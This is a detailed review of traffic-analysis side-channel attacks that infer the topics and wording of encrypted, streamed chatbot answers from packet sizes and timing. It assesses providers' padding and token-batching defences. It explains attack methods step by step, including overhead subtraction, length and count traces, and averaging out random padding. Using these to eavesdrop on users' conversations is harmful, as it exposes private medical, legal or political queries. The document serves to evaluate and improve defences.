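# How well existing defences stop encrypted LLM traffic from leaking conversations

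## What can an observer learn from encrypted chatbot traffic?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models (LLMs), programs that write text one small unit at a time. Most services send an answer over an encrypted connection while the model is still writing it. Encryption hides the words but not the size or arrival time of each message, which can reveal a good deal about the words. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, first showed that someone watching the connection could guess the subject of many answers and sometimes rebuild whole sentences. Providers responded by adding random filler to their messages or sending the text in larger pieces, and other researchers then attacked these defences.

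The attacker in this work is an observer who can record encrypted traffic but cannot decrypt it, such as an internet provider or a stranger on the same café Wi-Fi. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reduces the observer's view to the time, size and direction of each packet. In practice, the observer usually also sees the server's address, and so knows which company's service the user is talking to. A customer who probes a shared cache (a store of recently processed prompts) to find out what other people have asked is a different problem, which providers address by isolating the caches.

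### From the model to the screen

In March 2024 Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure and hosts AI models, asked one of its own models to "tell me something about portugal" and recorded the resulting traffic. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* gives the details.

The model produces its answer as a series of tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, often including the preceding space, and punctuation marks usually get their own tokens. Here the first token was "Port" and the second was "ug". Each token depends on the prompt and all the tokens before it, so the model has to generate them in order, and a long answer takes a while. The service streams the answer, sending each piece as soon as it is generated, so that the user doesn't have to wait for the whole answer.

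The usual format for this is called server-sent events. The server keeps the connection open and writes a short line of text whenever it has something new. On Cloudflare's service a line had roughly this form:

`data: {"response":"Port"}`

Only the token changes from one line to the next. The line then goes to TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic. TLS packs the data into records, encrypts each record, and puts a short unencrypted header containing the record's length in front of it. The records travel across the network in packets, and the user's browser decrypts them and adds the token to the screen.

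The leak comes from that length. Under the current version of the standard, IETF's *RFC 9846* (2026) (the IETF is the body that sets most internet standards), the length equals the length of the content, plus any padding, plus one byte for the type of content, plus whatever the cipher adds. Padding means extra bytes that disguise a message's true length. If the sender adds none, only the first term varies from one message to the next. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, write the relation as

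size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where the plaintext is the message before encryption, the ciphertext is the message after it, and C is a small constant. One more letter in the token means one more byte on the wire.

None of this breaks the encryption, and the observer never learns the key or any byte of the content. The protocol's designers knew about the exposure. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2024), a draft of the present standard, states that TLS "does not hide the length of the data it transmits". The standard lets a sender pad any record but leaves open when to pad and by how much. It also suggests that an application with its own padding may do better to pad at the application layer. Whoever runs the LLM service must therefore decide whether and how to pad, and before 2024 most operators had not thought they needed to make that decision.

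### From message sizes to lengths and counts

In Cloudflare's recording, the message carrying "Port" was 95 bytes long and the one carrying "ug" was 93. Subtracting the token's length, four letters or two, leaves a fixed overhead of 91 bytes in both cases. The table continues the answer with three more tokens, assuming the overhead stays the same.

| Token | Message size in bytes | Size minus 91 |
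|---|---|---|
| "Port" | 95 | 4 |
| "ug" | 93 | 2 |
| "al" | 93 | 2 |
| " is" | 94 | 3 |
| " a" | 93 | 2 |

The observer sees only the middle column but can easily find the overhead of 91. Anyone can open an account with the service, ask it something, and compare the known text with the traffic. Without an account, the observer can look for the smallest message in a recording, which probably holds a one-character token and so gives the overhead. Some services send the whole answer so far in every message, as ChatGPT did in early 2024. The length of a token is then the difference in size between one message and the message before it, or tᵢ = |mᵢ| − |mᵢ₋₁|, and the overhead cancels out.

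The right-hand column (4, 2, 2, 3, 2) is the length trace, the sequence of text lengths that an observer works out from message sizes. It depends on the model as well as the text, because models split words differently. *NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "severability", which DeepSeek's model splits into pieces of five and seven letters, and OpenAI's GPT into pieces of two, three and seven. These differences hardly hinder an observer who knows which service is in use, because the large vendors publish their rules for splitting text.

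If the server instead waits until it has three tokens and sends "Portugal" as one message of 99 bytes, the observer can subtract 91 and learn only that the tokens total eight characters. Eight characters can be divided into three tokens in 21 ways, or in 128 ways if the observer does not know how many tokens the message holds. Sending several tokens in one message is called batching. It helps by hiding the length of each token, but it may not be enough, because the observer can still calculate the total length of every group.

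Grouping can even give the observer a second signal. Zhang and colleagues found it in two forms at DeepSeek. The company's web chatbot sent one token per message, with an overhead of 102 bytes, but the messages came in bursts: one alone, then three close together, then two, then one. DeepSeek's API, the interface through which other programs use the model, put each group into a single message and kept a separate wrapper of about 264 bytes for every token inside it. A message of 804 bytes then almost certainly holds three tokens, because three wrappers take up 792 bytes and leave 12 for the text. Either way the observer arrives at the sequence 1, 3, 2, 1. This is the count trace, the number of tokens that arrive together at each step. (Zhang and colleagues call it Trace A, and the length trace Trace B.)

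How much a trace of token counts reveals depends on why the counts vary. DeepSeek's model can produce several tokens in one step, as can systems that use speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by guessing several tokens with little computation and then checking them together. More guesses pass the check where the text is predictable, so the counts depend on the text. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAI's API for GPT-4o put exactly two tokens into 98% of its messages. An observer can learn almost nothing from such uniform counts, but can still learn something from the length of each pair.

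Real recordings are more complicated than these examples because networks delay packets and a long message may travel in several of them. ChatGPT's web version, for instance, split messages above roughly 1,200 bytes. Weiss and colleagues had to reassemble the parts before they could subtract anything, which was possible because the splitting followed a fixed rule.

### The token-length attack of 2024

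A length trace alone fits an enormous number of possible texts. Weiss and colleagues give the example "She has a … and a …", where the observer knows that the missing nouns have four and five letters. English has about 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, so the sentence has some 800,000 grammatical completions. A chatbot's answer runs to hundreds of words and has far more possible wordings.

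The attack treats the problem as translation from token lengths into English. It first cuts the length trace into segments that roughly match sentences, using the fact that a token of length one is nearly always a punctuation mark (even the word "a" normally includes a space, making it two characters long). Two versions of T5, an openly available language model from Google, then translate the segments. The team retrained both on pairs of length sequences and real sentences. One model translates the first segment of an answer, and the other translates each later segment using the guess for the previous one as context. For example, a sentence about applying an itch cream makes a following sentence about how often to apply it more likely. Each model produces several guesses, and the attack keeps the one with the highest confidence score.

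In the paper's example, the sentence "I need more details about your rash." produces the token lengths 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5, 1. From these, the attack reconstructs "I need some details about your rash." Both sentences have the same token lengths, and for most purposes an eavesdropper would not care about the difference.

The attack works mainly because chatbots are predictable. They open with stock phrases and reuse the same structures for recipes, travel tips and warnings. Weiss and colleagues trained a model on GPT-4 answers from a public collection of 570,000 general-question dialogues, then tested it on 10,000 answers they had set aside. When they trained the same model on ordinary web text instead, its success rate fell to about 5%.

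The paper's headline figures are that the attack accurately reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%, but both cover only the opening segment of a response. For entire responses, the attack inferred the topic in 38% of cases and came close to the wording in about 9%. The opening is often the part that matters, since chatbots tend to restate the question there, but "27% of responses" still considerably overstates the result. Reports that give 29% and 55%, including Cloudflare's, follow the preprint that Weiss and colleagues posted in March 2024.

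The 53% also includes guesses that got the general subject right but the specific question wrong. The team scored each guess by its cosine similarity to the original, which measures how close two sentences are in meaning and reaches 1 when they agree fully. They asked 100 people to judge 50 pairs of sentences, and set the threshold for success at about 0.5 because most people considered the content exposed above that score. One pair that counted as a success, with a score of 0.66, has one sentence about alcohol and liver function and another about alcohol and sleep. Another pair, at 0.53, matches foods for mental focus with foods for weight loss.

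The attack needed quite specific conditions:

- The service had to stream its answers one token at a time, or nearly so, without padding or compression.
- The answers had to be in English, and the observer needed a stock of similar answers to train on.
- The subject had to resemble something in that stock. On prompts about unfamiliar topics the success rate for opening segments dropped from 53% to 28%.

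Real traffic met these conditions to varying degrees. In recordings of ChatGPT in a browser, the attack found the topic of 38% of opening segments at night and 36% by day, when OpenAI's servers more often grouped tokens together. For Microsoft's Copilot the figures were 41% and 30%, even though the attack's models had trained only on GPT-4's answers. The figure was 18% for OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs at the time. This pairing was an accidental early test of batching, with fairly encouraging results.

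An observer also has no way to check a guess, a limit that the percentages do not show. Cloudflare points out that a perfect reconstruction looks much the same from outside as one in which only the conjunctions are right. Its engineers reproduced the results on the researchers' own examples, but found that accuracy varied "immensely" with other prompts and models. They still thought the risk worth fixing.

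Weiss and colleagues began notifying vendors on 1 February 2024 and went public on 14 March. They proposed that services pad each message by a random amount, send tokens in larger groups, or hold back the answer until it is complete. The third option removes streaming altogether, and most providers' changes since then have been versions of the first two. Cloudflare began padding every streamed message with a field of random length.

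Such defences broke the assumptions of the original attack. With random padding, C is no longer a constant, so subtracting it gives the wrong lengths. OpenAI's API later replaced its strict pairing with groups of varying size, which defeats a model trained on pairs, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The 2024 percentages describe services before these defences, so they are a poor guide to what the same services leak now or to how well other attacks work. *Whisper Leak* learns to recognise topics from the raw sizes and times of encrypted messages, without recovering token lengths. *NETECHO* targets both sides of the conversation, using the length trace and the count trace together where a service exposes both.

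### What counts as preventing a leak

Whether a defence works depends on what the observer is after, and the attacks have three different aims.

The topic of a conversation is the least ambitious thing an observer can try to learn. An observer may want to assign each conversation to one of a list of subjects, or to pick out the few conversations that touch on a single subject. The second would be enough for a government watching for political dissent, which does not need the exact words. A defence prevents this leak if an observer who sees the traffic identifies topics no better than someone who knows only how common each subject is. That standard is demanding. Carlini and Nasr, in a paper whose abstract appears in Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, could tell medical conversations from coding ones on open-source systems with over 90% precision, using only changes in response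 speed, which padding does not hide.

The observer's second aim is to recover the text of the response. Following Weiss and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues count a reconstruction as successful if its semantic similarity to the original is at least 50%. A fair test of a defence compares the attack's reconstructions with guesses made without the traffic. Requiring zero similarity seems too strict, because chatbots' answers resemble one another and even a blind guess will share something with the real one. A defence that makes the attack no more accurate than blind guessing has prevented the leak, even if an occasional guess is right.

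The third thing an observer can learn is the prompt, which may be the most sensitive part because the user wrote it. It is also the hardest to recover. The prompt normally travels to the server as a single message, so its size reveals only its total length, and the observer has to infer the prompt from the answer. This is trivial when the answer repeats the question. The *NETECHO* attack is more systematic. It guesses a prompt, sends the guess to the same service, and keeps it if the resulting traffic resembles the victim's. The test for a defence is the same as for the response.

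A defence that stops an observer from achieving one aim does not automatically stop the others. Batching might well make it hopeless to reconstruct a conversation word for word but leave its topic easy to recognise, because identifying a topic takes far less information than recovering the text.

Studies of topic classification report their results in standard measures, including precision and recall. Suppose an observer records 1,000 conversations, of which 10 concern the target topic, and a classifier flags 20, eight of them correctly. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are real targets, here 8 out of 20, or 40%. Recall is the share of real targets that the classifier flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. A more cautious setting might flag only five conversations, four of them correctly, which would raise precision to 80% but lower recall to 40%.

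Every classifier of this kind allows such a trade-off, and plotting precision against recall at every possible setting gives a curve. The area under the curve, called AUPRC, summarises the classifier's performance as a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is perfect. If a classifier ranks conversations at random, its precision equals the share of targets in the data at any recall, so its AUPRC is about 0.01 in this example. It would be about 0.5 if half of the 1,000 conversations were targets.

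An AUPRC therefore means little unless the reader knows what share of the data is targets. A score of 0.7 would be remarkable with 10 targets in 1,000 but rather modest with 500. McDonald and Bar Or give the chance level in their experiments as 50%, though their 10,000 target queries and 11,716 others put it nearer 46%. Other studies report accuracy, the share of conversations that a classifier puts in the right category, and the baseline then depends on the number of categories. Pouryousef and colleagues reached 77% with six equally common kinds of prompt, compared with about 17% for guessing.

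## Which LLM services use which defences?

LLM companies have added defences in two rounds. Cloudflare added one in March 2024, after Weiss and colleagues reported the token-length attack. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft followed between August and October 2025, after researchers at Microsoft reported the Whisper Leak attack. Several other large providers send more than one token per message, which hides some information, though probably for reasons unrelated to security.

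The table lists what each provider does to the answers it streams. It separates APIs from chatbots because the same company often treats the two differently. The last column gives the date of the most recent evidence.

| Service | Defence | On by default? | Deliberate? | Evidence from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare Workers AI and AI Gateway | Filler of random length in a field called `p` | Yes | Yes | March 2024 |
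| OpenAI API | Random characters in a field called `obfuscation` | Yes, but customers can switch it off | Yes | September 2026 |
| Microsoft Azure | The same field as OpenAI | Apparently | Yes | November 2025 |
| Mistral API | Filler in a field called `p` | Apparently | Yes | November 2025 |
| xAI API | Protected, method not public | Apparently | Yes | November 2025 |
| Google API | About five or more tokens per message (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Yes | Probably not | 2025 |
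| Anthropic API | About five or more tokens per message (Claude 3 Haiku) | Yes | Probably not | 2025 |
| Alibaba API | About five or more tokens per message (Qwen2.5) | Yes | Probably not | 2025 |
| DeepSeek API | One to three tokens per message | Yes | Probably not | 2025 |
| Amazon API | Seems to group tokens, details unclear | Unclear | Probably not | 2025 |
| ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini chatbots | Several tokens per message, plus padding | Yes | Yes | 2025 |
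| DeepSeek chatbot | None | – | – | 2025 |

### Cloudflare's padding

On 14 March 2024, the day the token-length attack became public, Cloudflare announced that it was padding the streams of two products, Workers AI and AI Gateway. Workers AI runs models on Cloudflare's own machines. AI Gateway is a proxy that passes customers' requests to the LLM provider they have chosen and relays the answers.

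Cloudflare's service streams JSON objects, short text records made up of named fields, so its engineers left the token itself alone and put the filler in a new field called `p`. Two lines from the company's sample stream show the effect:

`data: {"response":" a","p":"abcdefghijklmnopqrstuvwxyz012"}`

`data: {"response":" southern","p":"ab"}`

The first line has two characters of text and 29 of filler, and the second has nine of text and two of filler. The message with " a" is therefore 20 bytes longer than the one with " southern", although its text is seven characters shorter. The filler is the alphabet in order, but that doesn't matter because the encryption hides it and the observer sees only its effect on the length.

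Programs that read JSON usually ignore unknown fields. Cloudflare could therefore switch the padding on for every customer at once without asking anyone to update their software, and users noticed no difference.

Cloudflare's AI Gateway pads the answers it relays, even if the provider sends them unpadded. This made it a quick remedy in 2024 for developers who didn't know whether their provider had added a defence. But it protects only the connection between Cloudflare and the customer. An observer between the provider and Cloudflare still sees the encrypted traffic as the provider sent it.

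### The disclosure of 2025

For more than a year after that, Cloudflare was the only company known to pad its API. In June 2025, Microsoft researchers began notifying 28 LLM providers about their Whisper Leak attack. (The 28 may be a count of models rather than providers, because the researchers also tested 28 models, several of them from the same companies.) They sent technical descriptions and demonstrated the attack to providers that asked. They worked with Microsoft's Security Response Center and delayed publication until November to give providers time to make changes.

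Four companies had done so by then:

- OpenAI and xAI in August 2025
- Mistral in September
- Microsoft in October, after rating the problem as one of moderate severity

Other providers declined to act, for various reasons, and several never replied despite repeated attempts to reach them. The researchers did not name any of these companies, and elimination is not a reliable way to identify them. Google, Anthropic and Amazon are not on the list of providers that had made changes, but any of them might have been working on a fix or might have thought its existing grouping of tokens sufficient. Meta is not on the list either, yet the researchers thanked it for its help in addressing their findings.

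Microsoft described the fixes in a blog post on 7 November 2025. OpenAI had added a field called `obfuscation` to its streamed messages, containing random text of variable length. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, had copied it. Mistral had added a parameter called `p`, the name Cloudflare had used the year before. Microsoft also listed xAI as protected but didn't explain how. Microsoft called these changes an "industry-wide response", though they covered only four companies.

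Azure's fix covers the models that Azure hosts, including those from other companies. The researchers had tested DeepSeek's R1 on Azure, for example, and someone who uses R1 there should now receive padded messages. DeepSeek's own API used only grouping when Zhang and colleagues examined it. The protection a user gets therefore depends less on the model than on which company runs it and which interface delivers the answer.

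Microsoft also advised worried users to prefer providers that had added defences. This is sensible, but few people could follow the advice, because most providers do not advertise their defences and somebody using a medical or legal chatbot may not know which company's model it uses. Microsoft's other suggestions were to avoid sensitive subjects on untrusted networks, use a VPN, or choose a service that does not stream.

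### OpenAI's option and its imitators

OpenAI's defence is the best documented of the five. *Create a model response*, a page of OpenAI's API reference from September 2026, lists an option called `include_obfuscation`. When the option is on, OpenAI adds random characters to every "delta event", a message that carries a new piece of the answer. OpenAI describes this as a mitigation for side-channel attacks.

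The option is on by default. OpenAI suggests turning it off to save bandwidth if the customer trusts the network between its application and the API. Few developers are likely to do this, because the saving is small. But users, whose conversations might leak, have no way of knowing which setting the developer chose.

OpenAI's documentation for its Ruby library lists the same option for Chat Completions, an older interface that many programs still use. The option seems to have arrived in August 2025, with the update to OpenAI's Python library that added GPT-5. It was in use in a GPT-5 stream from 8 November 2025, where the first message had no text but included ten characters of filler, "krULCx6FpP".

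It is less clear how OpenAI chooses the amount of filler. The company says the field is there to "normalize payload sizes", which suggests that short tokens get more filler than long ones to make message sizes similar. Microsoft describes the filler as random text of variable length, which suggests that the amount doesn't depend on the token. If every message were exactly the same size, an observer could learn nothing about the token from the size, whereas random filler only makes differences in token length harder to detect.

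Other companies have adopted OpenAI's format, including the padding option. In Microsoft's June 2026 API reference for Azure, the streaming options have the type `OpenAI.ChatCompletionStreamOptions`, so Azure's customers can probably switch the padding off as OpenAI's can. The Russian technology company Yandex offers an OpenAI-compatible API, and an example in its *Create a request* includes `include_obfuscation`.

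The table leaves out Yandex because the Yandex example is weak evidence of a defence. A company that copies OpenAI's interface will tend to copy the whole list of options, and a server can accept an option without acting on it. Anyone with an account could check by requesting a streamed answer and looking for the filler. The same check would work for Mistral and might reveal what xAI does.

This copying also weakens an argument that Zhang and colleagues make about why padding is rare. Most LLM companies offer APIs in OpenAI's format so that customers can switch providers without rewriting their programs. Adding a new field could break some of those programs, and Zhang and colleagues think this worry often deters companies more than the work of writing the code. Cloudflare's experience in 2024 already suggested that the risk was manageable. Now that OpenAI has added a padding field to the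 format itself, other providers can pad using a field that many programs already expect.

### Grouping that happens to help

Google, Anthropic and Alibaba had no announced defence in 2025, but their APIs sent several tokens in each message, so an observer could not see individual tokens. In the Whisper Leak recordings, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models averaged at least about five tokens per message.

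The researchers think these companies group tokens to send fewer network messages or refresh the user's screen less often. This is a guess, but a plausible one. Each message in Cloudflare's 2024 recording had 91 bytes of overhead, often for a token of two or three letters. In that format, sending five tokens together instead of separately cuts the overhead from 455 bytes to 91. A company with millions of users therefore has good reason to group tokens even if it doesn't know about traffic analysis.

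DeepSeek groups tokens as a by-product of how its model generates text, as do inference engines that use speculative decoding. This grouping hides the lengths of individual tokens but creates the count trace.

OpenAI's reasons for grouping tokens are harder to judge. The dates do not fit well with Zhang and colleagues' speculation that the grouping in its API may be a simple countermeasure to the token-length attack. They report that the API was already sending tokens in strict pairs in 2023, before Weiss and colleagues began notifying companies of the attack in February 2024. Stopping the attack could explain why OpenAI later made the groups less regular, but not why it started grouping tokens.

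Sources also disagree somewhat about the numbers. Zhang and colleagues put the APIs of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in one category, with about two tokens per message. Of the three, they tested only OpenAI's in detail, with GPT-4o, and they seem to have extended the figure to the others. The Whisper Leak figures come from recordings of Google's and Anthropic's own models, so they are probably the better guide to those two companies. However, those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well behave differently.

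Grouping tokens hides just as much from an observer when the company didn't intend it as a defence, but it is then harder to rely on in future. A provider that groups tokens for efficiency may switch to smaller groups when it wants text to appear more smoothly. Its engineers would have no reason to treat this as a security decision, and customers would probably not hear about it. Padding in a documented field is easier to hold a company to. If OpenAI removed its padding, it would have to change its public API reference or leave it visibly wrong.

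### Seven ways to deploy a model

An inventory of providers covers only part of the route, because many people reach a model through another company's website or app. Zhang and colleagues looked at dozens of applications and sorted them into seven scenarios, according to who runs the model and how the answer reaches the user. This is their classification as of 2025, with letters replaced by descriptions:

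| Scenario | Examples | Defence in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot run by a vendor of open models | DeepSeek, SiliconFlow | None |
| API run by a vendor of open models | DeepSeek, SiliconFlow | One to three tokens per message |
| Chatbot run by a large vendor of closed models | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini | Several tokens per message, plus padding |
| API run by a large vendor of closed models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | About two tokens per message |
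| Another company's chatbot using a large vendor's API | Glass Health (medicine), Harvey (law) | Grouping between vendor and chatbot only |
| Another company's chatbot using a padded source | Applications on Cloudflare, LMArena, Vercel AI | Padding between source and chatbot only |
| API of a self-hosted inference engine | vLLM, SGLang | A varying number of tokens per message, from speculative decoding |

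Zhang and colleagues conclude that only the large vendors' own chatbots have a full set of defences. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each control both the server and the app, so they can change the format at both ends without having to accommodate anyone else's software. An observer of these chatbots sees only packets of several thousand bytes, each containing several tokens and some padding.

"Full" means that the chatbots both group and pad, as far as Zhang and colleagues could see from the traffic. They ran experiments only on the other six scenarios, so they did not test how well the combination works. Not every chatbot that a vendor runs itself has both defences, since DeepSeek's had none at all.

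Chatbots built on another company's model are less well protected. Zhang and colleagues found that such a chatbot typically receives grouped or padded messages from the API but then sends the text to the user one token at a time, without padding. Common tools for building these sites, including Next.js and FastChat, did not support padding. People use some of these chatbots for sensitive questions, such as medical ones on Glass Health and legal ones on Harvey.

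The padded category is partly hypothetical. Cloudflare did use padding, but few self-hosted systems offered anything similar, and Zhang and colleagues had to add padding to vLLM themselves for their experiments.

Zhang and colleagues also use labels that can mislead. They call a defence "active" if a company changes the stream on purpose to hide information, and "passive" if it just sends several tokens together. Yet they label the grouping in OpenAI's API as passive when a program uses the API directly and as active when a chatbot relays the output, although OpenAI sends the same messages in both cases. The "active" label for chatbots like Harvey is therefore no evidence that anyone meant to protect their users, and Zhang and colleagues themselves count these users as unprotected.

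The classification is most out of date on APIs. Zhang and colleagues write that API traffic remains unpadded and that, to their knowledge, only Cloudflare explicitly claims to pad it. That stopped being true in August 2025, when OpenAI introduced its obfuscation field. Mistral and Azure followed within about two months. The survey may rest on observations from before the change, or the team may have overlooked the field because they reconstructed their API traces partly from the plain text of the answers, which does not include the filler.

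The row for large vendors' APIs now needs to be split, because OpenAI's API pads messages by default, while grouping tokens is the only known defence for Google's and Anthropic's. If OpenAI still groups tokens as it did for GPT-4o, its API has both of the measures that put ChatGPT in the fully defended category. A chatbot that uses this API now receives padded messages from OpenAI, but its users don't benefit unless the chatbot's developer also pads the messages sent on to them.

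## Does padding hide what is being said?

Padding hides the individual words of a conversation well, but it hides the topic much less reliably. It conceals token lengths, so an observer cannot run the 2024 attack that used them to rebuild sentences. The observer can still count and time the padded messages, though, and in some tests that was enough to recognise a topic.

### Random and fixed-size filler

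With random padding, the server draws a new number for each message and adds that many characters of filler, whatever the text is, and an observer sees sizes that vary from message to message. With fixed-size padding, the server adds enough filler to bring every message to the same target size. If the target is 12 characters, " is" gets nine characters of filler and " southern" gets three.

Cloudflare's published sample stream has random padding. Descriptions of OpenAI's padding field differ. OpenAI's phrase "normalize payload sizes" suggests a fixed size, while McDonald and Bar Or describe random text of variable length.

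The GPT-5 stream from 8 November 2025 settles the question, at least for that model and date. The request asked for the author, genres and publication year of *The Lord of the Rings*. Without its other fields, the message with the first letter of "J.R.R. Tolkien" looks like this:

`{"content":"J","obfuscation":"iRAAQPuX204"}`

The table compares four messages from this stream with four from Cloudflare's sample.

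| Service | Text | Bytes of text | Bytes of filler | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | " is" | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Cloudflare | " a" | 2 | 29 | 31 |
| Cloudflare | " southern" | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Cloudflare | " European" | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| OpenAI | "J" | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| OpenAI | ".R" | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| OpenAI | " Tolkien" | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| OpenAI | "Adventure" | 9 | 3 | 12 |

OpenAI's text and filler total 12 bytes in each of the 43 messages that carry text. (A quotation mark counts as two bytes, because JSON puts a backslash in front of it.) The observer sees 43 messages of identical size and cannot tell "J" from "Adventure". Both descriptions of the field are correct, because the filler varies in length to keep the total constant.

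The stream's three other messages carry no text. Compared with the 43 that do, the opening message is 32 bytes longer, the one that ends the answer is 16 bytes shorter, and the last, which contains usage statistics, is 192 bytes longer. These differences are all multiples of 16. All 46 messages are consistent with OpenAI measuring each message without the obfuscation field, then adding enough filler to reach the next multiple of 16 bytes.

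Rounding up adds less filler than padding every message to the size of the longest one, but it can leak a little. In this stream, the parts of a message that never change took up 260 bytes, and the next multiple of 16 is 272. A text of more than 12 bytes would therefore make the message 16 bytes longer. Few English tokens are that long, so the observer would rarely learn anything. But the unchanging parts include the model's name. If the name were eight bytes longer, any token of more than four characters would make the message longer, and the observer could tell which messages contained one. OpenAI could prevent this by rounding up to a larger multiple, which would add more filler.

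### Why random padding protects a word better than an answer

If a server adds between 0 and 31 bytes to each message, with every number equally likely, the padding averages 15.5 bytes. Its standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is √((32² − 1)/12), or about 9 bytes. Tokens average about four and a half characters, so the noise in a single message is about twice as large as the average token length it hides.

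Suppose an observer wants to know whether a message contains " is" or " southern", which have three and nine characters. Padding adds 0 to 31 characters, so after subtracting the fixed overhead, the observer gets a number from 3 to 34 for " is" and from 9 to 40 for " southern". Any number from 9 to 34 fits both words equally well. The size rules out one of them only 6 times in 32, so the observer's best guess is right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the message could contain any word in the vocabulary, its size alone is almost useless for identifying the word.

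Random padding hides the length of a whole answer less well than the length of a single message, because the random amounts partly cancel out when added together. If an answer has 400 messages, the padding adds up to about 400 × 15.5 = 6,200 bytes. The standard deviation is 9.2 × √400, or about 185 bytes, since independent noise grows only with the square root of the number of messages. An observer who adds up all the sizes, then subtracts the overheads and the expected 6,200 bytes, gets the length of the whole answer to within about 185 characters two times out of three. An answer of 400 tokens has some 1,800 characters, so the typical error is around 10%.

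This estimate is less useful than it looks, because the observer can already get 1,800 characters by counting the 400 messages and multiplying by an average of four and a half. Adding up the sizes helps when an answer's tokens are unusually long or short. An answer whose tokens average four characters has 1,600 characters, and one whose tokens average five has 2,000. Both take 400 messages, but their summed sizes differ by more than twice the noise. A classifier can use such differences, in parts of an answer as well as in the total, without reconstructing any words.

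The range of 0 to 31 bytes is an assumption, because Cloudflare has not published its range. The filler in its seven sample lines runs from 2 to 37 characters. A wider range would make the total harder to estimate but add much more data. To make the error as large as the 1,800-character answer, the server would have to draw padding lengths from 0 to about 310 bytes, adding an average of 155 bytes to each message. With fixed-size padding, averaging does not help the observer, because there is no random part to cancel out.

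Cloudflare wrote that with random padding "the attacker essentially loses the required input signal". This is fair for the attack it was responding to, because that attack translates individual token lengths into words. Weiss and colleagues also checked vendors' defences on the vendors' behalf, but published no figures. Recognising a topic is easier than recovering words, and the evidence on whether padding prevents it is less reassuring.

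### The test on Azure

McDonald and Bar Or tested padding on real traffic from gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that Microsoft hosts on Azure. They recorded two sets of conversations in parallel, one with the obfuscation field and one without it, and measured how well a classifier could pick out a single topic in each.

The main Whisper Leak experiment tested whether a classifier could recognise conversations about the legality of money laundering. A language model wrote 100 versions of the question, from "Is money laundering illegal?" to "Is it a no-no to launder money?", and the researchers sent each one 100 times. The other conversations began with unrelated questions from Quora. The researchers added extra spaces at random places in the prompts to keep the provider from reusing cached work. They held back 20 of the 100 versions for testing, so the classifier had to recognise phrasings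 that were not in its training data.

The padding test used LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees, with the size and arrival time of every message as input. LightGBM's median area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) over five trials was 97.5% without padding and 92.9% with it.

That drop is small. If the mix of conversations was the same as in the main experiment, chance would be about 46%, and padding would leave roughly nine tenths of the classifier's margin above chance. Differences between recordings can affect the score as much as padding does. In the main experiment, the same kind of classifier scored 91.3% on the same model without padding, lower than the padded score here. The two sets in the padding test are still comparable with each other because the researchers collected them side by side.

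McDonald and Bar Or think the remaining success "likely stems from timing patterns and cumulative size distributions". Cumulative sizes would help through the averaging effect, which fits their description of the padding as random in length. But if Azure copied OpenAI's rounding rule along with the name of the field, there was no random noise to average out. Any information left in the sizes would have come from messages whose size crossed a multiple of 16, or from messages that carried something other than text. The number of messages would have helped the classifier whether the padding was random or followed the rounding rule.

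McDonald and Bar Or are more optimistic about the practical risk than the score suggests. They write that padding weakens the attack enough that it probably no longer poses a practical risk "under current attack techniques", but that better attacks could change this. Their blog post makes the first claim but leaves out the warning about better attacks. They seem to reason that a small loss in AUPRC can mean many more false alarms when the target topic is rare. This may well be right, but they give no precision figure for the padded traffic. Both worked for Microsoft, whose fix they were judging.

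The test could easily understate what an observer can do. It used only one of the study's three classifiers. Another, based on the language model BERT, did clearly better than the other two in a separate experiment with up to 121,111 recordings of Azure's GPT-4o, and all three were still improving as the researchers added data. However, the researchers chose gpt-4o-mini for their summary of defences because it was highly vulnerable and hard to protect with the defences they tried. Padding might work better on other models, but they did not test it on any others.

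### When only the token counts remain

Zhang and colleagues found a much more favourable result for one service and a worse one for others. In their simulations, padding made the length trace useless, so the accuracy of topic classification fell to what the count trace alone could achieve.

How much padding helps then depends on how much the token counts reveal, which Zhang and colleagues had already measured on six systems. They used ten medical topics and ten legal ones. The medical prompts described a patient's symptoms and asked which disease on a list fitted best. The legal prompts dealt with types of contract clause, such as severability. For each system, the team collected between 5,000 and 10,000 traces, trained a classifier on 80% of them and tested it on 10%. In one version of the experiment, the classifier could also use lengths. Guessing among ten equally common topics would be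 right 10% of the time.

| System | Lengths available: medical / legal | Counts only: medical / legal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek chatbot | 98% / 93% | 73% / 55% |
| DeepSeek API | 94% / 89% | 73% / 54% |
| GPT-4o API | 73% / 81% | 11% / 10% |
| Chatbot built on GPT-4o | 92% / 89% | 11% / 11% |
| vLLM chatbot | 92% / 90% | 78% / 65% |
| vLLM API | 87% / 86% | 77% / 61% |

For GPT-4o, hiding the lengths left the observer unable to tell what a conversation was about. The API put two tokens into nearly every message, so the token counts were the same for a question about pneumonia as for one about anaemia. Given three guesses at the topic, the classifier was right about 27% of the time, compared with 30% for random guessing.

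From DeepSeek's counts alone, which vary with the text, an observer could identify the right disease nearly three times out of four and place it among the top three 91% of the time. The same goes for the two vLLM systems, which ran with speculative decoding. Padding alone would therefore make an observer's results less accurate than they are today, but would still leave users of such systems badly exposed.

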